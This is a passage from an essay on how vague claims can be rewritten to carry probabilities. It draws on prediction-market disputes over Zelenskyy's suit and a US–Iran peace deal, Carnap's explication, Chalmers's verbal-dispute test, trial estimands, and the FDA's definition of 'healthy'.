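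A change of tense sounds harmless, but it changes the claim. "The drug reduced pain" concerns patients whom somebody has already measured, while "The drug reduces pain" extends to people nobody has studied. Suppose a supplement improves recall of a word list by one word on average, and that the benefit varies between people along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two words. Then these claims are true or false as follows:

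| Exact claim | Result |
|---|---|
| It improves recall on average | True |
| It improves recall for more than half of people | True (69 per cent) |
| It improves recall by at least three words for more than half of people | False (16 per cent) |
| It improves recall for everyone | False (31 per cent do worse) |

"The supplement improves memory" could express any of the four. Before the study, a scientist might reasonably have given the top one a probability of 0.9 and the bottom one a probability of almost 0. If the study confirms only the claim about the average, colleagues will still say that it confirmed "the finding". If someone then repeats the experiment on a different group and finds no benefit, the result may not contradict the original sentence, which never specified the group.

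### A president's jacket

Bets ought to be a strict test of whether people mean the same thing by a claim, because money depends on how it is interpreted. On Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events, a "Yes" contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that on 22 May 2025 traders began betting on "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president had worn military-style clothes since Russia's invasion in 2022. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt.

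In February, a reporter at the White House asked Volodymyr Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he promised to wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word also covers uniforms and coordinated outfits. The English word was hard to apply too. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a menswear expert told *Wired* that the disputed outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that "most people would not think of that as a suit". Alxatib and Pelletier proposed strict and generous senses of "tall" that differ in a similar way.

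When traders challenge a result, Polymarket passes the dispute to UMA, a separate system in which holders of its digital tokens get one vote per token. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports three votes on the suit. On 25 and 30 June, more than 92 per cent of the voting power went to "No Suit Yet". In the last dispute, opened on 4 July, 93.25 per cent went to "No Suit" and 5.44 per cent to "Yes". The contract settled as No on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

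The voters could also have chosen "Unknown / 50-50", an option for questions with no clear answer, but it received 0.02 per cent of the vote. If the case was borderline, this option was the closest to theories that treat a borderline sentence as half true. It would have paid both sides 50 cents, even though "Yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final period.

The Defiant reports that UMA's voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. That precedent may explain the large majorities better than a shared understanding of the word "suit", since many newspapers had called the outfit a suit.

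### A permanent peace

In 2026 traders bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Manifold's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?* reproduces the rules, which defined the phrase in detail. An agreement had to explicitly indicate that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or use equivalent language, and explicitly temporary agreements did not count. Both governments also had to sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or publicly confirm that a qualifying one had been definitively established.

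On the weekend before the deadline of Monday 15 June, both governments announced an agreement. By that Monday, the various contracts had attracted more than $345 million of trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The memorandum contained wording that supported each side of the bet. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations", but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Critics also held that the official signing took place only on 17 June, when President Trump signed in France. Supporters of "Yes" relied on the two governments' earlier announcements, which the rules allowed if both were clear enough.

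The contract settled as Yes. On 17 June, while token holders were still voting, The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that over 99 per cent of voting power backed "Yes". The same day, Trump called the document "a memorandum of understanding" and threatened to resume bombing if he didn't like it. A group of losing traders has threatened to sue.

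One of them, who lost about $2,300, calculated that 565 people had voted and that seven large holders, all voting "Yes", had 50.3 per cent of the votes. If "No" had under 1 per cent of the vote, "Yes" would still have had about 98 per cent without those seven, which counts against Ynetnews's conclusion that they effectively decided the outcome. A better criticism is that the votes were not independent. UMA takes tokens from voters in the minority and gives them to the majority, so each voter does best by voting as they expect the majority to vote. A holder who thinks the memorandum is temporary, but is 90 per cent sure that the majority will call it permanent, has a financial reason to vote "Yes". The trader also found links between at least three digital wallets that had bet on "Yes" and voted for it, though nobody has established that this changed the result.

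Even a correct ruling would not have meant that the peace was permanent, because the contract concerned what an agreement indicated, and fighting can resume a week after a treaty promises lasting peace. Ynetnews reported continued attacks by both sides after the ruling. A newspaper that had quoted the contract's price as the chance of permanent peace would have confused the chance that peace would last with the chance that an agreement indicated it would.

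### What the price measures

De Finetti's fair prices require bets that someone can settle beyond dispute. Otherwise, it is unclear which claim the price gives a probability for. A trader who pays 20 cents for "Yes" on the suit gets a dollar if and only if the token holders rule "Yes". If 20 cents is her fair price, her probability for that ruling is 20%.

People can keep trading during a dispute, and are then betting on how the arbitrators will decide, as *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* points out (Chepkova 2026). More than 57 per cent of the $242 million traded on the suit contract changed hands in the last six days, after the contract should have settled, when Zelenskyy could no longer do anything to affect the result. Trading on the Iran contract for 15 June stood at over $120 million on 17 June and finished at $177 million, the figure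 in CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*.

Before the event, a price mixes the two kinds of doubt. Suppose that voters always rule correctly on clear cases. Let L be the probability that the event clearly happens, b the probability of a borderline case, and r the chance that voters would rule "Yes" on one. The fair price is

L + b × r.

In May 2026 a trader might have given probability 0.1 to a full treaty, 0.3 to a memorandum with mixed wording and 0.6 to no agreement. If she thought voters would accept the memorandum with probability 0.2, her price was 0.16. Another trader who agreed with her about the diplomacy, but gave a probability of 0.9 to voters accepting the memorandum, would have paid 0.37. The price can fall anywhere from L to L + b, the lower and upper probabilities that supervaluationists assign to the sentence. For a bet on whether Anna is tall, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, and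 the price within it depends on the judges.

For a football match, b is close to 0. Nobody expects a dispute over whether Brazil beat Japan, so the chance of a ruling that Brazil won is nearly equal to the chance that Brazil wins, and we can safely call the price the probability of a Brazilian win.

Voters do not always rule as the facts suggest, though, even when the question has no vague words. Earlier in June 2026, UMA's voters settled a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. They ruled "No", although traders argued that the company had sold in time and merely disclosed the sale after the deadline. The contract's price included the chance that evidence of a sale would arrive too late.

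A market price is also not any one person's probability, and it can differ from the traders' average. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders care only about their expected winnings and each stakes a limited budget, their average probability at a price p can be anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At 20 cents, the average probability of a "Yes" ruling on the suit could have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36.

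The word "suit" in the contract has some meaning independent of how the token holders vote. If it simply meant whatever they call a suit, the price would be the probability of the original sentence as well as of the ruling, but looking at photographs of the jacket would be pointless except as a clue to other people's votes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about games. A scorer's ruling may be final, but the scorer and the players are still applying the scoring rule, and the scorer can get it wrong. If a goal were whatever the scorer called a goal, the scorer would have no rule to apply. The losing traders in both disputes complained that the rulings were wrong, which makes sense only if the words had some meaning before the vote.

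The betting price gives the strict view some support, because the price is for a ruling, which is an exact event like the jury's verdict on whale oil. But it doesn't show that "Zelenskyy wore a suit" had no probability. Someone who follows Cheeseman can still weigh the possible meanings of "suit", and may treat the vote as weak evidence about which one English speakers use. The evidence is weak because the voters were a few hundred token holders who had a precedent to follow and faced a penalty for dissent.

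Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, settles its own contracts under a rulebook that an American regulator oversees, rather than by a vote of token holders. That may make r easier to predict, but a trader there still has to judge how Kalshi will interpret a contract's wording.

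## How to rewrite a claim so that it can have a probability, and what is lost

Traders have to guess how a platform will interpret a contract because its wording leaves something open. Anyone who notices the ambiguity beforehand can rewrite the claim so that it has a probability. This can be as simple as replacing "tall" with "over 190 cm", which gives the claim about Anna a probability of 0.5. It is harder to do this without losing what people wanted to know.

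### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose. His fullest account is in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes two steps. The first is to make clear which concept one has in mind, for example by listing cases to which it plainly does or doesn't apply. The second is to state rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory in which it will be used.

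The everyday concept of a fish serves fishmongers well, but biologists need one that supports general laws. Carnap used "piscis" for the concept they adopted, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, which excludes whales. Samuel Mitchill in effect brought this concept to the whale-oil trial, where the issue was which oil the Legislature wanted its inspectors to check. Contaminated whale oil is no better than contaminated cod oil, so the everyday concept, which included whales, arguably suited the inspections better.

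Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use it in place of the old concept where it matters, although it may reclassify some clear cases, as "piscis" does with whales.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it appears in many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: its definition and the laws containing it are simple. This matters only when candidates are otherwise about equally good.

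A concept can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree, and the requirements can conflict. If biologists had kept whales among the fish to stay close to ordinary speech, fewer laws would hold for all fish. Carnap thought that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, only more and less useful ones.

The philosopher Arne Naess called one expression more precise than another if it allows only some of the interpretations that the other allows. Greater precision in this sense narrows the range of possible probabilities. For example, specifying that the cut-off for "tall" is somewhere between 189 and 191 cm reduces the range for the probability that Anna is tall from 0.25–0.75 to 0.45–0.55.

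Carnap also explicated the word "confirm". "The experiment confirmed the hypothesis" may mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and t for a chosen threshold, the two meanings are

P(H | E) > t and P(H | E) > P(H).

A positive test for a rare disease might raise the probability that a patient has it from 0.001 to 0.05, so the diagnosis is more probable than before but still improbable.

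In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Suppose it rained this morning. The rain seems to confirm the claim "It rained and the Moon is made of cheese", since half of the claim has come true. Whatever confirms a claim also seems to confirm everything that follows from it, so the rain confirms that the Moon is made of cheese. The first step is correct if "confirm" means "make more probable", and the second is correct if it means "make probable", but no single meaning makes both correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap himself sometimes failed to distinguish the two meanings in the first edition of his book.

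### Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute

Before replacing a word, it is worth finding out whether people disagree about anything else. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word about which the parties still disagree, and which is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is one, they disagree about more than the word. If there is none, the dispute was almost certainly verbal.
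4. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, ban that as well and start again.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the definition as an example of a simple and largely unproblematic explication. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, shape and orbit. If they stop using the word "planet", their only remaining disagreement may be about how astronomers should use words.

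When each side offers a definition, Chalmers replaces the word with numbered versions. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂). If they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their disagreement is real. If they agree on that and all similar questions, they were only disagreeing about what "freedom" means.

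The two doctors who had different limits for the migraine pill can do the same, using "safe₁" for the strict limit and "safe₂" for the lenient one. If the rate of serious reactions lies between the two limits, they agree that the pill is safe₂ but not safe₁. They still disagree about whether the clinic should stock it, so their dispute was not merely verbal. If they ban "should" too, they may have no words left to express the disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he doesn't think it shows that a moral dispute is empty. He expects it only with words for especially basic concepts.

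Some verbal disputes matter a great deal. Chalmers notes that whether a contract has been fulfilled may depend on what a word covers, and that the word "torture" affects how people feel about an act, whatever distinctions philosophers draw. The traders who argued over Zelenskyy's jacket could all see what he was wearing, but they couldn't settle their bets without deciding what counted as a suit.

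Chalmers also considers Williamson's view that "tall" has a hidden boundary. He thinks that even if Williamson is right, two people who know someone's height but disagree about whether he is tall are having a verbal dispute. Someone who agrees with Chalmers can ignore the hidden boundary and ask only for the probabilities of heights.

### Stating the quantity first

Statisticians have a procedure for rewriting claims about causes and effects. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, defined apart from any statistical method. The sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart urged their colleagues in 2021 to state it before choosing a method. A researcher has to name the units (such as people or schools), the population they come from, the conditions to compare and the outcome. If Yᵢ(a) is the outcome that person i would have under condition a,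 the average effect in a population of N people is

(1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(treated) − Yᵢ(untreated)].

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers need a further assumption to connect the estimand with their data. If they state the estimand separately from that assumption, a critic can accept the question and reject the assumption.

Medical researchers also specify how to handle events after treatment begins, such as a patient stopping the drug or dying. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients the drug and 100 a placebo. On the drug, the disease returns in 20 patients, and 15 others die before it can return. On the placebo, it returns in 30, and 2 others die. If the outcome is "the disease returned while the patient was alive", the drug does better, with 20 cases against 30. If the outcome is "the disease returned or the patient died", it does worse, with 35 against 32. The question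 "Does the drug prevent the disease from returning?" doesn't specify which outcome to use.

Even a complete description of the methods may not make clear which question a study answered. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2023) discusses a trial of baricitinib, a drug for eczema. The researchers discarded measurements taken after patients stopped the drug or took extra medicine, and used a statistical model to fill the gaps, so the published figure described an imaginary situation in which everybody kept taking the drug and nobody got extra medicine. The article reporting the trial didn't explain this, and because the analysis included every patient, a reader might expect the figure to show what would happen in ordinary practice.

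*Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials published in 2020 in six leading medical journals. In 98 per cent of the reports, the researchers didn't try to describe what the treatment effect represented. In 54 per cent, a reader couldn't work it out from the methods either.

An international guideline formally introduced estimands to drug trials in November 2019. Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used*, searched applications for UK trials from 2011 to 2020 and found 81 that tried to define one. Such attempts rose from 0.1 per cent of all applications before the draft guideline to 2.1 per cent in the year after the final version, but the proportion that were correct barely changed. In 43 per cent of the 81, researchers defined the population as the patients whose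 data they would analyse rather than the patients the question concerned. Researchers may have improved since 2020, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the experts who revised CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting trials, could not agree on adding estimands.

### Is coffee good for most people?

"Coffee is good for most people" lacks several parameters and contains both a vague quantity and an evaluative term. Suppose a doctor wants to decide whether to recommend coffee to her middle-aged patients. She might fill the gaps like this:

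| Left open | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Dose | Three 240 ml cups of black filter coffee a day |
| Comparison | Three cups of water instead |
| Population | Adults aged 40 to 69 living in the UK on 1 January 2027 |
| Time span | Ten years from that date |
| Outcome | Death from any cause |
| "Most" | More than half |

Other choices could change the answer. Coffee will probably look better compared with sugary cola than with water. The time span matters too, because regular drinkers who give up coffee often have headaches for a few days, and in a week-long study these would count in coffee's favour.

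With her choices combined, the claim becomes that more than half of these adults would survive the ten years if they drank coffee but die if they drank water. Suppose 5 in 100 would die if they drank water. The other 95 would survive anyway, so coffee can't save them, and the claim has a probability of 0 however healthy coffee is. The doctor must either give up "most" and compare death rates, or pick an outcome that coffee could change for most people.

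If she drops the word "most", she claims that fewer of these adults would die within ten years if they all drank the coffee than if they all drank water. A 2017 review by Robin Poole and colleagues found that people who drank three cups a day were about 17 per cent less likely to die during the studies than people who drank none. But coffee drinkers differ from other people in many ways, and some people give up coffee because they are ill. The doctor might give a probability of 0.2 that coffee causes the whole difference, 0.4 that it causes part of it, and 0.4 that it does nothing or causes harm, which makes her probability for the claim 0.6.

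If she keeps "most", she might choose sleep as the outcome and claim that more than half of these adults would sleep at least as long after drinking the coffee as after drinking water. Trials have generally found that caffeine shortens sleep, so she might give this claim a probability of 0.1.

Both rewrites are reasonable, but one is six times as probable as the other, although the doctor has used the same evidence throughout. A third option is to let people judge for themselves what is good:

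| Rewritten claim about these adults | Her probability |
|---|---|
| For more than half, coffee makes the difference between surviving and dying | 0 |
| Fewer would die if all drank coffee | 0.6 |
| More than half would sleep as long with coffee | 0.1 |
| More than half would choose the coffee if they knew its effects | 0.7 |

A survey could test the last claim, but people might choose coffee for its taste, and choosing something doesn't make it good for them.

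The remaining value judgement is how much sleep a longer life is worth. If coffee causes the whole 17 per cent difference, deaths fall from 5 to 4.15 in 100. Averaged over everyone, that is about 16 extra days of life within the ten years. Losing 20 minutes of sleep a night over those ten years adds up to about 1,200 hours. One person may think the extra days aren't worth the lost sleep, while another may count the extra waking hours as a second benefit. The doctor can put a probability on each effect and say in a separate sentence whether she thinks the extra life is worth the lost sleep. A patient who values sleep differently can then use her probabilities and ignore her recommendation.

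These claims aren't completely exact. The claims about deaths and sleep compare two futures, at most one of which will happen, so the clairvoyant would need to know what would have happened as well as what will. A trial that randomly assigned people to coffee or water could estimate the average difference, but it couldn't identify the people coffee had saved.

### Twenty-nine answers to one question

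In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a test of how much results depend on who analyses the data. They gave 29 teams the same data on 2,034 footballers in four European leagues and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin. These ranged from 0.9 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.9 (nearly triple), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The types of statistical model the teams used explained little of the variation in their results.

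In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl blamed the question, because they found at least four interpretations of it in the teams' reports. Some teams compared the rates of red cards without adjusting for anything. Most looked for discrimination, so they tried to compare players who were alike in everything except skin tone. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few tried unusual methods to see what they would find.

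An invented example shows why the interpretation matters. Suppose defenders get 10 red cards per thousand matches and forwards get 4, whatever their skin tone. If 60 per cent of dark-skinned players and 40 per cent of light-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are forwards, their overall rates are 7.6 and 6.4. Dark-skinned players then get about 19 per cent more red cards, although referees treat players in the same position identically. A team that ignores position would find this difference and a team that adjusts for it would find none, but both would be correct because they are answering different questions.

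Most of the 29 teams never stated a question, so Auspurg and Brüderl couldn't sort them by interpretation and measure how much of the spread this explained. Instead, they chose the question about discrimination, defined it exactly, and ran hundreds of reasonable analyses of the same data. The results of these analyses varied much less than the teams' results.

This is good evidence that a clear question narrows the range of answers, but it doesn't show how much of the original spread the vague question caused. Auspurg and Brüderl decided which analyses were reasonable, and a computer running those analyses doesn't make the mistakes or odd choices that 29 teams can make. A direct test would give some teams the vague question and others the exact one.

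Making a question exact probably wouldn't remove all the variation in results. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 researchers reanalysed data from 100 published studies, with at least five of them testing one claim from each study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent supported the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Only 34 per cent of the effect sizes came very close to the original. The researchers list five sources of variation: ambiguous questions, different ways of measuring a concept, different ways of preparing the data, different ways of building a model, and undetected errors. They don't estimate how much each contributes.

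The psychologist Anne Scheel argues in *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong* (2022) that most claims in the psychological literature are so poorly specified that attempts to test them are bound to fail. People who try to measure what share of published findings is false wrongly assume that the literature is a collection of well-defined claims, when it includes generic ones like "Exercise improves memory". Scheel's "most" is also vague, and she supports it by argument, not by a count. If she is even partly right, estimates of how many findings are false partly measure how the people checking chose to interpret the claims.

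### What the US government means by "healthy"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which foods may carry the word "healthy" on their labels. Its 1994 definition set limits on total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, and usually required some vitamins, protein or fibre. In 2015 the agency objected to the word on Kind snack bars because the nuts in them contained too much saturated fat. Yet some heavily sweetened cereals qualified, because the definition had no limit on sugar. The definition was exact, but many nutritionists thought its results were absurd.

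The agency issued a new definition in December 2024. A food must now contain a minimum amount from at least one of the groups that the government's dietary guidelines recommend, such as vegetables, fruit, whole grains or dairy. It must also stay within limits for saturated fat, sodium and added sugar that vary by group. A serving of a grain product, for example, may have up to 5 grams of added sugar, 230 milligrams of sodium and 1 gram of saturated fat. Nuts, salmon and olive oil now qualify. So does plain coffee, because the agency accepts water, tea and coffee with fewer than 5 calories a serving.

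"This cereal is healthy" can now have a probability. If a manufacturer knows that a recipe meets every other condition and estimates a 0.9 chance that a serving has at most 5 grams of added sugar, the claim has a probability of 0.9. By Carnap's criteria, the new definition is as exact as the old one and much closer to what nutritionists mean by the word, but less simple.

Cereal companies objected that the agency's 2022 draft would exclude the great majority of their products. Other critics wanted the agency to consider how heavily processed a food is, but it declined. The nutritionist Marion Nestle has long argued that health claims on packaging exist to sell food. A single food may also not be healthy in itself, since a person who ate only olive oil would soon become ill.

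The agency put the rule into effect in April 2025 and gave manufacturers until February 2028 to comply. The definition follows the dietary guidelines of 2020, but new guidelines in January 2026 recommended full-fat dairy products. A cup of whole milk has about 4.5 grams of saturated fat, more than twice the 2-gram limit set for dairy in 2024. A shopper who sees the word on a label learns that the food meets the agency's limits, but not whether those limits are right.

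### Changing the subject

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method doesn't solve philosophical problems. People who are puzzled by an everyday concept want to understand that concept, and giving them a scientific one instead is, he wrote, "to change the subject". He also argued that nobody can show that a replacement is any good without relating it to the original. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why we need the replacement if we can understand the original concept exactly enough to do that.

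We can recognise a good replacement without understanding the original exactly, just as anyone can see that 150 cm is too low a cut-off for calling a volleyball player tall without knowing the right one. Brun notes that Carnap expected the preliminary clarification of the original to use inexact words.

Carnap answered the charge of changing the subject by saying that many traditional problems arise only from the vagueness of everyday language, so it is no loss if they vanish when someone states them exactly. That fits Hempel's puzzle about confirmation, which depended on using one word in two senses. It doesn't fit a patient who asks "Is coffee good for me?" and hears about death rates among British adults. He wanted advice about himself and wasn't confused, but the doctor answered a different question because she had evidence about it.

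*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* raises a similar objection to numbered senses. Chalmers offers no theory of when a new word is still about the same topic as the old one, and he assumes that we control what our words mean. Neither he nor Carnap has a formal test for whether the topic is the same. In practice, a writer can ask whether someone who learned the answer to the new question would still want to ask the old one. A patient who asks whether coffee is good for him, and hears that it slightly lowers death rates, may well ask again because he sleeps badly. A farmer who asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and hears the probability of at least 1 mm of rain at his farm between midnight and midnight, probably won't. Printing the original sentence beside the rewrite also helps, because readers can then see what has changed.

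### Values inside a definition

A definition can also make a value judgement look like a fact. Once the FDA has set a sugar limit of 5 grams, a laboratory can find that a cereal is healthy, and this sounds as impartial as a measurement of the cereal's weight. But the choice of limit depends partly on how much sugar the agency is willing to let people eat in return for whole grains they might otherwise avoid. To follow Alexandrova's advice to make such judgements explicit, an agency can publish its reason for each limit, along with how many products would pass under a stricter or looser one.

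The choice of estimand can also involve a hidden value judgement. Kahan and colleagues report that in 79 per cent of the trials in which some patients died, but death wasn't part of the outcome, the researchers estimated what the effect would have been if those patients had lived. None of them explained how the patients might have survived. That quantity can be exact and still be of little use to a doctor, whose patients sometimes die. By using a standard statistical program, the researchers decided, perhaps without noticing, that deaths should not count against the treatment.

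### When to stop

Every definition uses words that are a little vague. The doctor's claim about coffee mentions living in the UK, but some people divide their time between countries. If she defined residence by the number of nights spent in the UK, she would have to say what counts as a night.

Carnap thought we should make a concept only as precise as our purpose requires. A question passes the clairvoyant test if its doubtful cases hardly affect the probability, but someone with a decision to make can use a looser check. If the strictest and most generous interpretations of a vague word give probabilities that lead to the same decision, the word needs no further definition. Suppose the doctor will recommend coffee if the probability that it lowers death rates is above 0.5. Counting people with a second home abroad might move her figure from 0.60 to 0.601, so she needn't define "living in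 the UK" further. But "coffee" without "filter" would include boiled coffee, which raises cholesterol. If including it reduced her figure to 0.45, she would need to specify "filter coffee".

The astronomers' definition of a planet passes this check, although "cleared the neighbourhood" sounds vague. In 2006 the astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Mars has the lowest ratio of the eight planets, at about 5,100, while Ceres, the largest asteroid, has 0.33 and Pluto 0.08. A cut-off of 1, 10 or 1,000 gives the same eight planets. If astronomers found a body around another star with a ratio near their chosen cut-off, they would have a reason to define the phrase more exactly.

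Adding detail also narrows the group a claim applies to. The doctor's finished claim covers adults aged 40 to 69 in one country who drink three cups of one kind of coffee for ten years. A 25-year-old student in Brazil who drinks espresso can't apply it to herself without further assumptions. "Coffee is good for most people" seems to include her, which is part of its appeal, but nobody can say how probable it is.
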